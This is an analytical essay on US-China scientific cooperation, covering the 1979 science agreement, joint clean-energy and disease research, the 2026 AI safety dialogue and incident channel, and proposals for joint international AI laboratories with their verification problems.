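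The agreement did produce good science. In the 1990s the CDC, the American disease-control agency, and Beijing Medical University followed nearly 250,000 pregnant women in China. They found that taking folic acid around the time of conception cut serious defects of the brain and spine by 79% in a high-risk northern region and by 41% in the south. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* says this research has helped prevent millions of birth defects. It also credits joint influenza surveillance with improving the seasonal vaccine.

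Critics say China gained more from the agreement. In 2017 American patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement but brought no commercial benefit to the United States. Student exchange was lopsided too. In 2023 about a quarter of all international graduate students in the United States were Chinese, while a reported 469 Americans were studying in China. When the agreement came up for renewal, 14 Republican members of Congress asked the secretary of state to delay it on security grounds. Denis Simon, a scholar of Chinese science policy, replied in Asia News Network's *US, China renew long-standing science and technology agreement* that the major joint projects had posed no security risk.

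Most joint research happens between universities and does not need a government agreement. In 2015 China overtook Britain as the leading source of co-authors for American researchers. CSIS reports that the number of joint papers has fallen since 2018, when the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many scientists of Chinese origin. Chinese collaboration with the European Union kept growing.

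Collaboration appears stronger in some medical fields. Xinhua's *Sino-US collaboration in health sciences benefits the world* (2026), a Chinese state media report, cites a study by the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, which found that joint papers rose over ten years by 78% in genetic epidemiology and 56% in liver disease. But these are only a few fields, and the number of joint papers could have risen over the whole decade while falling in its second half.

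### The renewal of December 2024

The agreement came up for renewal in August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, for six months each time, while they negotiated. They let it lapse on 27 August 2024 and signed a five-year extension on 13 December.

The new text covers only cooperation between the two governments, while the 1979 version also encouraged cooperation by universities and companies. According to McKenzie (2024), the State Department said the agreement covers only basic research and excludes work on critical and emerging technologies. The state-run Beijing Review lists artificial intelligence, semiconductors and quantum computing among the excluded subjects, and climate, oceanography, geology, influenza and air-quality data among those still covered. A joint AI project would therefore need a new legal basis.

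The American negotiators also obtained an annex on sharing data and a clause against detaining visiting researchers or barring them from leaving the country. CSIS presents a promise of access to places, institutions and data as another improvement, but the 1979 text already contained that promise in the same words, and China still restricted access.

China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a specialist commentary on Chinese patent law, calls the agreement "a narrow and weak bridge", though better than none. It points out that the English text makes joint work subject to each country's "regulations", but the Chinese text uses a term for lower-ranking rules. Officials could use the discrepancy to take back rights that foreign partners thought they had secured. In April 2025, four months after the signing, the press reported that the State Department planned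 to close the office responsible for such agreements.

Scientific cooperation between the two governments has not revived much since. CGTN's *Shifting tech landscape* described exchanges as continuing in the spring of 2026, but its examples were mostly student visits, a seminar for teachers and talks between experts.

### The Clean Energy Research Center

In Beijing in November 2009, Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, a programme in which teams in both countries worked on cleaner coal, electric and hybrid vehicles, and energy-efficient buildings. Its planned budget was at least $150 million over five years, half from each side, and each government paid its own researchers. Joanna Lewis, who has studied 434 bilateral clean-energy agreements with China, says in *How to Cooperate with China on Climate* that this funding arrangement gave both countries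 a stake in the outcome, and that the researchers drew up their work plans together. She considers it the most ambitious bilateral project any country has attempted with China on climate and energy.

The founders worried most about intellectual property. Chinese rules at the time gave any improvement on imported technology to whoever made it, which could leave an American company without rights to a better version of its own product. So each research team had to agree on a "technology management plan" before starting work, and both governments endorsed the plans. Partners kept the rights to their earlier inventions. They promised to negotiate in good faith over non-exclusive licences for anything they invented together, so that the owner could sell the same technology to others. In one case a Chinese company wanted exclusive rights to an American partner's technology, and the plan helped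 the American side refuse without a quarrel.

GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, found that American participants shared previously developed technology with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. Two companies in the vehicle programme said they would not share any such technology in joint research. Companies were more willing to exchange test results. Some partners saved months of testing by pooling data on batteries, which have to be discharged repeatedly to see how they age.

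By the end of 2015 the center had supported about 1,100 researchers and produced 26 patent applications and 15 products, including software for managing energy use in buildings. Nobody had set targets, so GAO could not tell whether this was a good return. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American firms thought the program had helped China get ahead in electric vehicles. The companies shared so little that their patented technology seems unlikely to have contributed, although know-how can spread in other ways. China had also funded battery research for years.

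### Did the center lead to the 2014 climate announcement?

On 12 November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26–28% by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Officials at the departments of Energy and State told GAO that the announcement was possible because of trust built through the research center and through a Climate Change Working Group that the governments had set up in 2013.

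Those officials were describing their own programmes. The center's managers even counted "major diplomatic outcomes" as a measure of performance, and claimed a part in seven of them. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *2016 Energy Track II Consensus Document* (2016), from a dialogue between outside experts who do not officially speak for their governments, says that the center and the working group "truly changed the dynamic". But the working group was itself a form of climate diplomacy, so crediting the two together may overstate the contribution of joint science.

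*How a deal was sealed*, Goodell's detailed account of the negotiations, gives the center no role. It dates their start to February 2014, when the American climate envoy, Todd Stern, called his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. The Chinese leadership was interested but not eager, so Obama wrote to Xi in March. In June his administration announced a plan to cut emissions from power stations, which the American negotiators could point to in the talks. Obama wrote again in September, and later that month a Chinese vice-premier told him that Xi would agree to the deal. The Chinese proposed numbers only in late October.

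Stern and Xie trusted each other to some degree, but they had got to know each other over dinners at climate conferences rather than through joint research. In *Cooler Relations (II)*, an American negotiator says that such deals don't happen just because of a good relationship, but adds that "it helps." Orville Schell, a writer on China whom Goodell interviewed, said there was no warmth between the presidents. Xi also had reasons at home to act, since air pollution was making people ill and angry.

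The center's clearest link to the climate talks is Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, whose department ran the American half. In July 2014 he spent a day in Beijing with Stern and Chinese officials discussing what different emissions cuts would cost. Joint research may have informed that discussion, but nobody has shown that it did.

The order of events also suggests that both the center and the announcement came from presidents who wanted to cooperate on climate. Obama and Hu created the center at a summit. A month later their governments clashed at the Copenhagen climate conference, before the center's researchers had started work. In November 2014 the White House announced that Obama and Xi had extended the center for another five years in the same package as the new targets. The center probably gave officials useful contacts and something easy to agree on, but the announcement would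 very likely have happened without it.

The announcement was also a mild form of risk cooperation, since each country chose its own voluntary target and neither accepted inspections by the other. Even so, the cooperation was repeatedly interrupted. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in 2020, and again in 2026 after Joe Biden had rejoined. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with the United States and, on the same day, cancelled several meetings between the two militaries. Years of cooperation on energy and climate did not protect the military channels, which are meant to prevent an accidental war.

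### Disease control after SARS

SARS, a new coronavirus disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people worldwide. Chinese officials hid its extent for months. Afterwards, the American CDC and its Chinese counterpart expanded their work together. Americans helped train Chinese epidemiologists and improve influenza laboratories, and the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China* (2009) mentions a Chinese official based at the American agency's headquarters in Atlanta. Like the seismologists who measured nuclear tests, these scientists worked on the danger itself, so trust between colleagues had an unusually good chance of producing a timely warning.

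In 2013, scientific cooperation seemed to be building trust between the two countries. On 31 March China reported the first three human infections with a new bird flu, H7N9, and published the virus's genetic sequences the same day. Within two weeks it had sent a sample to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. But by 2018 the scientists were sharing less, even though they had known each other longer. American officials were complaining that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples for more than a year, and the two governments were starting a trade war.

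Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had also shrunk, from about 47 to about 14, since Trump took office in January 2017. An American epidemiologist who trained field investigators inside the Chinese agency left in July 2019 because her post was ending. The CDC denied that this had delayed its knowledge of the new disease.

Chinese officials did share some information when COVID-19 appeared. Wuhan authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and on 3 January George Gao, the head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, discussed it by telephone with Robert Redfield, the head of its American counterpart. Redfield later recalled urging Gao to look for patients with no link to the market where the outbreak seemed to have started. Redfield said Gao was in tears a few days later because he had found many such patients.

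The governments did not follow the scientists' example. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but officials told them not to publish without permission. The sequence became public on 11 January because Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post it online. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Redfield had offered to send a team in the first week of January, but China did not admit American experts until mid-February, as part of a WHO mission.

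Even without the staffing cuts, an American epidemiologist at Gao's agency could have gained only a day or so at the start, because Gao himself reportedly learned of the outbreak from messages circulating online on 30 December. After that, the obstacle was an order from above, which affected the Chinese agency's own scientists as much as their guests. A larger office would still have had more people to call in Wuhan, and the epidemiologist might have heard doubts that Gao could not express by phone.

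Joint research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology made suspicion worse. The United States had helped pay for the work, and the Congressional Research Service states that China cut off access to it in 2019. After the pandemic began, many Americans suspected that the virus had escaped from the institute. The American government asked for laboratory records of the research it had funded but did not get them, and in 2023 it barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. The two sides had not agreed in advance on what the Americans could inspect if something went wrong.

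### Could a space-station model work?

Stephen Roach, a Yale economist who used to run Morgan Stanley's business in Asia, proposes much more ambitious cooperation between the two countries. His 2026 paper *From Russia With Love* argues that the International Space Station survived because its designers made each partner depend on the other. Roach would build the same dependence into joint projects on AI, quantum computing and fusion, with shared laboratories and datasets. Once both sides had put in enough money and people, they would lose too much by leaving. He would also bring universities and companies back into the 1979 agreement and make it binding, so that it no longer came up for renewal every five years. He also asks for protection against exit bans and for fair treatment on data, although the 2024 text already has clauses on both.

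A reader who replied to the essay accepts that the station was a success but doubts that it can serve as a model. The reader argues that the station was a single project with clear limits, while AI, chips and biotechnology are whole industries with military uses, and no treaty could set clear limits on them. The reader predicts that the two countries will separate in advanced chips and frontier AI computing, keep cooperating a little in basic science and public health, and compete in products such as electric cars.

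Much of the disagreement is about dependence, which Roach thinks holds joint projects together. According to the reply, American politicians increasingly see it as a security risk, and recent policy supports that claim. The 2024 renewal of the science and technology agreement left out AI, Congress has barred NASA from most work with China, and both governments have restricted the sharing of genetic data. Dependence would also be hard to build into a joint AI project. The International Space Station's partners need each other every day, but a partner that had helped train an AI model could copy it and leave. Fusion fits Roach's idea better, and the United States and China already make parts for the same fusion reactor, ITER.

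Roach mainly wants better science. Even if a Chinese-American project lasted as long as the International Space Station has, it might do no more for AI safety than the station did for nuclear arms control.

It is also unclear what Washington could offer. Unlike Russia in 1993, China has plenty of money. Roach himself cites an Australian index that ranks China first in 66 of 74 critical technologies, though the index measures research rather than finished products. Another reader asked why China would help a competitor that wants to contain it.

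## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safety

The science agreement that the United States and China renewed in December 2024 does not cover AI. The two governments have dealt with AI risk outside that agreement, mostly at meetings between their leaders. Since 2023 they have agreed on a few modest measures, without having run a joint AI project first. Both countries belong to ITER, but nothing suggests that building a fusion reactor together helped them reach these agreements.

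### Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the dangers of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain. Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

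*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts to the talks while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like its climate talks with Washington, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. China suspended the climate talks in 2022 over a dispute about Taiwan, and it could also suspend AI talks that serve the same purpose.

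Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, even though China had broken off nuclear arms-control talks that July over American arms sales to Taiwan. Their statement does not cover AI that interprets radar warnings or recommends targets, which could strongly influence such a decision. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends agreeing on specific red lines instead.

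The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on the American side's staffing arrangements, which did not survive the change of president in January 2025. Officials did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years, a gap that Xiao calls remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

### From Beijing to an incident channel

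Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Neither side announced an agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Expectations for the first meeting were low. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought the two sides might try to agree on what counts as a frontier model (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

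Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed a communication channel for AI in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China*, 2026). After the visit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another session of the dialogue by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

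The White House calls these arrangements the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses the term for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve ordinary software. According to the White House, China agreed to use the term too (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

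The published terms do not define an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, which narrows the definition but does not settle it. For example, if an AI agent running on American servers broke into a Chinese power company's network, it is unclear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing, how soon, or whether it would have to identify the company that built the agent. Most frontier models belong to private companies, so a government may not know about an incident until a company reports it.

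The governments have also not announced which offices will staff the channel, and a hotline only helps if someone with authority answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call with the US defence secretary.

The US government has set a limit on where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

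### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have gone beyond warnings and begun to establish common tests. After the meeting, Trump said only that the leaders had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", adding that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

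The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI in a television interview, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in the other, AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The second, narrower version would let a drone choose its own target if the attack did not count as major. Both are weaker than the Lima statement, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds.

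In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), which is at least compatible with Bessent's account. But by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Bessent did not mention inspections or a deadline.

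Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of that meeting, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Chip limits and accusations

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington had eased controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, which Bessent said was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged, but that the chip dispute remained unresolved.

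American officials also accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. One way is to ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on its answers. China replies that the United States wants a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead.

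In September, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep the chip restrictions in order to slow China down. A Chinese state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether an American who proposes a joint slowdown wants safety or a longer lead over China.

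### Fear, bargaining and expert talks

Fear best explains why the Trump administration became willing to talk to China about AI. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems, and Amodei turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Before the Beijing summit, American and Chinese officials quietly discussed an emergency channel. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes this to alarm about Mythos in both capitals. It quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue Biden's dialogue and found them uninterested, but who said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

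The two countries share dangers that neither can remove alone. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua cites, as examples, the misuse of biology by small groups and cyber incidents that look like deliberate escalation. But fear of Mythos also pushed the countries apart. A government that fears a technology may want to keep it from its rival as well as talk to the rival about it. In June the American government restricted foreign access to the model, and it later limited an updated version to approved American users.

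Bargaining between the leaders better explains the timing. Every bilateral step since 2023 came out of a meeting between the two presidents, and in 2026 the AI measures were part of larger packages. In September, for example, the two sides extended a trade truce, and China promised to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal. Bessent led the American side on both trade and AI. Here too, cooperation followed a political thaw. By the Beijing summit, relations had been recovering for about six months from a confrontation over tariffs in 2025. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States had by then eased some chip controls, and China had suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026.

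Nobody has shown that either side made a trade concession in return for the incident channel. AI also seems to have been a minor topic in Beijing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. November's chip restrictions did not prevent the Shenzhen understanding. The AI measures probably required so little of each government that neither needed a concession from the other to accept them.

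Experts had been meeting for years in track-two dialogues, where participants do not officially represent their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run one on AI and security since 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in 2023, and their organisers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own.

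In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, including some from leading American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. It argues that even competitors gain from sharing some of this work, such as methods for measuring risk, because an accident would hurt all of them.

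The experts' proposals somewhat resemble what the governments later agreed. After the Beijing summit, a Tsinghua specialist recommended technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about AI incidents, but American officials had already been exploring such a channel before the summit. The Singapore meeting took place during the two years in which the governments held no AI dialogue, so agreement among scientists was not enough to restart official talks. The Tsinghua centre itself describes track two only as a supplement that can eventually support official talks. Like the seismologists in the test-ban dispute, experts could prepare options but depended on leaders to want them.

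### Does trust have to come first?

Many of the people involved think self-interest is enough for the two countries to cooperate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was unnecessary. In her view, Trump and Xi only had to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Bessent likewise said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

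MacCarthy and Schonander partly agree. They want officials and technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, without either side making its precautions conditional on the other's. They would leave out chip controls, access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open models, which anyone can download and modify. They say the Lima statement worked this way too, since each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons and the two governments negotiated only when and how to say so.

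MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with the self-interest view about limits. They write that red lines and restrictions on releasing models should come only after gradual confidence-building "restores a minimum level of trust". Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to move faster and thinks the dialogue should aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Triolo suggests that the governments could define red lines for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much of the next phase.

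The agreements so far don't settle this dispute, because neither government would be much worse off if the other broke one.

| What the two governments have promised | Whether the other side can tell if they keep it |
|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | No, because command systems are secret |
| Officials hold a dialogue on AI (2026) | Yes, by whether they turn up |
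| Each side can alert the other to serious AI incidents (2026) | Only in part, because a concealed incident may never come to light |
| Humans are involved in major military action (2026) | No, unless they allow access to military systems |

A limit would be different, because a country that kept to it while the other cheated could fall behind. Self-interest alone would not justify that risk, so MacCarthy and Schonander are right that something more is necessary, but it could be verification instead of trust. The superpowers trusted each other very little when they limited strategic missiles in 1972, but they could detect cheating by satellite, and in 1988 they measured each other's nuclear tests. MacCarthy and Schonander propose no inspections or other means of verification, and without them the two countries would have to trust each other a great deal.

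Exchanging best practices is also unlikely to build much trust, because a government that intended to cheat would still take part to learn how its rival tests models. A candid warning would be better evidence of trustworthiness in Kydd's sense. If a government reported a dangerous failure in one of its own country's models before anyone else had noticed, it would embarrass itself and perhaps expose a secret, so a government with something to hide would be less willing to do it. The incident channel might therefore build more trust than the dialogue, but only if the two governments agree that such failures count as incidents.

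## Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 does not restrict what companies in either country can build. A "CERN for AI" would go much further, but its advocates disagree about its purpose and which governments should belong. Only some of them consider including rival countries.

### Four laboratories with one name

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an early version, an "AI Safety Project", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), citing CERN and ITER as precedents. The project would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and access to advanced models to find technical ways to reduce the risks. It would not build frontier models. Control over the results would matter less than in the other designs, because a method for making AI safer does most good if every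 developer adopts it. Ho and colleagues warned that the project might not get access to the best models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them.

Brundage, a co-author of the paper who worked at OpenAI at the time, later proposed something much larger. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he imagines a coalition of companies and countries that starts small, keeps growing and in time becomes the world's leading developer of advanced AI, for civilian use. Its members would first design chips and buildings that protect a model even from the most capable thieves, because today's biggest data centres are not very secure and the most secure ones are small. Next they would work on safety together, test each other's models and agree on how to proceed. They would wait until then to pool their computing power and trade secrets and build AI well beyond human ability.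 Finally, they would share it with the world, often as weaker copies.

Brundage wants to concentrate the technology while sharing control of it. The more serious a decision, the more parties would have to approve it. Some decisions might be left to people chosen at random, since they would have no rival project to protect. He calls military AI one of the hardest parts and is unsure what to do about it.

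In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually refers to industrial policy. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has called for one. *CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents the laboratory as a way to help Europe catch up with the United States and China. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the same think tank, sets out a detailed design. The members would be EU countries and close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They would build general-purpose models that hospitals and manufacturers could trust, and would keep ultimate control, with advice from two boards of independent experts. Other countries could join later, on terms that protected sensitive technology. Because the founders are not rivals, this laboratory would not bring adversaries together.

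In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that two rival countries, the United States and China, merge two of their most successful AI companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory they call "OpenSeek".

### How OpenSeek would end the race

Goldstein and Salib start from each government's fear that the other might gain complete military dominance by building sufficiently powerful AI first. A country that saw itself falling behind would therefore have a reason to attack while it still could. Both countries would be safer if they got the technology at the same time.

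Arms control is the usual remedy for such a race, but Goldstein and Salib don't think it would work here. A country that gives up frontier AI loses new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals. AI models are easy to share, though, because a copy costs almost nothing and the owner keeps the original. The leading country could let the other catch up at any time by handing over its model. But neither would believe the other's promise to do so, since a government could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

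The proposed joint laboratory is meant to solve that problem. As long as the laboratory was the best in the world, each government would know it had the best model. Both would put their AI investment into the laboratory, so it would soon have more computing power than any competitor and could pay the highest salaries. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions, each suited to the country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the finished models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies. The laboratory could take more care over safety because doing so would no longer mean falling behind.

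### Copying, leaving and cheating

The plan allows both countries to copy the model. Goldstein and Salib call leaks between the two countries' researchers "a feature", because both sides are supposed to know everything. This would be hard for American officials to accept, since they would be giving China the same abilities they accuse it of extracting from American models. The plan also leaves open what happens to the copies afterwards. Either government could strip its copy of safety training, adapt it for cyberattacks or pass it to an ally, and the laboratory could not get it back.

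Goldstein and Salib don't discuss what would happen if a partner left. The departing country would keep the current model, whatever its researchers had learned and any data centres on its own territory, and would lose access only to later models. OpenSeek would not create the daily dependence between partners that has kept the International Space Station going. A break-up might at least leave the two countries roughly equal in AI. But a government would be most tempted to leave when it thought it could make the next big advance alone, which is also when a new race would be most dangerous.

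A secret parallel project run by one of the partner governments is the hardest case. Goldstein and Salib's only protection against it is that the joint laboratory would stay ahead of everyone else. This protection is weaker than it seems, because that government would already have every model and method the laboratory had produced. Any private improvement on them would put the secret project ahead without the other partner knowing.

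How far in front would depend largely on chips. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each country has *C* chips and commits a share *s* of them to the laboratory. The laboratory then has 2*sC* chips and a cheat has (1 − *s*)*C* left for its secret project. As a fraction of the laboratory's computing power, the secret project has

(1 − *s*) / (2*s*).

If two countries each commit 90% of their chips to a joint laboratory, either could use the rest for a secret project about 6% the size of the laboratory. If each commits half, the secret project could be half the size of the laboratory, and if each commits less than a third, it could be larger than the laboratory. The problem is worse when one country starts with far more chips. If the United States had ten times as many chips as China and both committed 90%, the chips the United States held back would exceed China's whole contribution.

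OpenSeek would therefore work only if both governments committed nearly all their chips and could check that the other had done so. That would require inspectors or monitoring equipment in every large data centre in both countries, a kind of verification that neither government has accepted. If they did accept it, they could use it to enforce a limit on training runs without merging any companies. Goldstein and Salib could still argue that a laboratory is better than a limit, because it lets both countries keep the benefits of AI. But the laboratory could not be the first step towards trust, because it would need strict verification from the start.

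Brundage takes these problems more seriously. He would try dividing the laboratory's secret methods among separate teams so that a defector could take only some of them, though he admits this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. He also points out that a member with a secret project could use its votes to slow the laboratory down while its own project caught up.

### Intelsat and the value of a large lead

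Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent for a country sharing an important technology in which it was far ahead. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, a consortium to own a global communications satellite system.

The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. It chose to share because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries. Otherwise the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

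Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but never below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Those three partners' votes were then enough, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

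COMSAT, a private company the American government set up for the purpose, managed the system and paid other companies to develop the technology. The first satellite went up in April 1965, eight months after the agreement, and the network covered the world by 1969. In return for the favourable terms, the United States had promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its lead to be smaller. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

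The United States leads most of its allies in AI, as it did in satellites in 1964, but it has no comparable lead over China. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that DeepSeek's r1 model matched the performance of recent American reasoning models. China therefore has little reason to accept a minority vote in an American project. The allies also have more leverage than in 1964. The United States needed them to agree on ground stations and radio frequencies for its satellites, but for AI it depends on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Forethought thinks this makes a shared project more valuable to the United States but slower to negotiate.

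The military stakes are also higher for AI than they were for Intelsat. Armed forces built their own classified satellites and left Intelsat to mainly commercial traffic. But the same AI model can plan a delivery route or a cyberattack. Intelsat also never brought rivals together. The United States used it to compete with the Soviet Union, which launched its own smaller system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

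Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The note is explicitly tentative. It proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip supply. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

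Unlike OpenSeek, this plan includes defences against a partner that cheats. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. If the technology allows, they would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them to agree. Leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centres. Forethought intends these measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing control from its allies once the project succeeds.

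China would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes Washington would refuse to include it, but it could join later. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the equity. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. China would have to give up its own frontier AI for a product that the United States largely controlled, and would probably regard the offer as an ultimatum.

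### Companies, speed and inspectors

Governments paid for CERN's accelerators, but private companies own most frontier models and the chips that train them, so a newcomer would struggle to compete. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that a European laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. But they argue that DeepSeek did well with relatively modest resources, and that changes in how developers train models have given newcomers a chance to compete. That may be enough to get a European laboratory close to the frontier, but it is not enough for OpenSeek or Brundage's coalition, which are supposed to lead the field.

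Those two plans therefore depend on existing companies. Brundage thinks companies might join because the alternative could be nationalisation or crippling regulation, and because governments would be valuable customers. Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire companies to do the development, as Intelsat did. These are reasonable inducements for a company worried about its position, but one that expects to win has much less reason to join. A government might have to compel it, which would take far more political will than paying for a particle accelerator.

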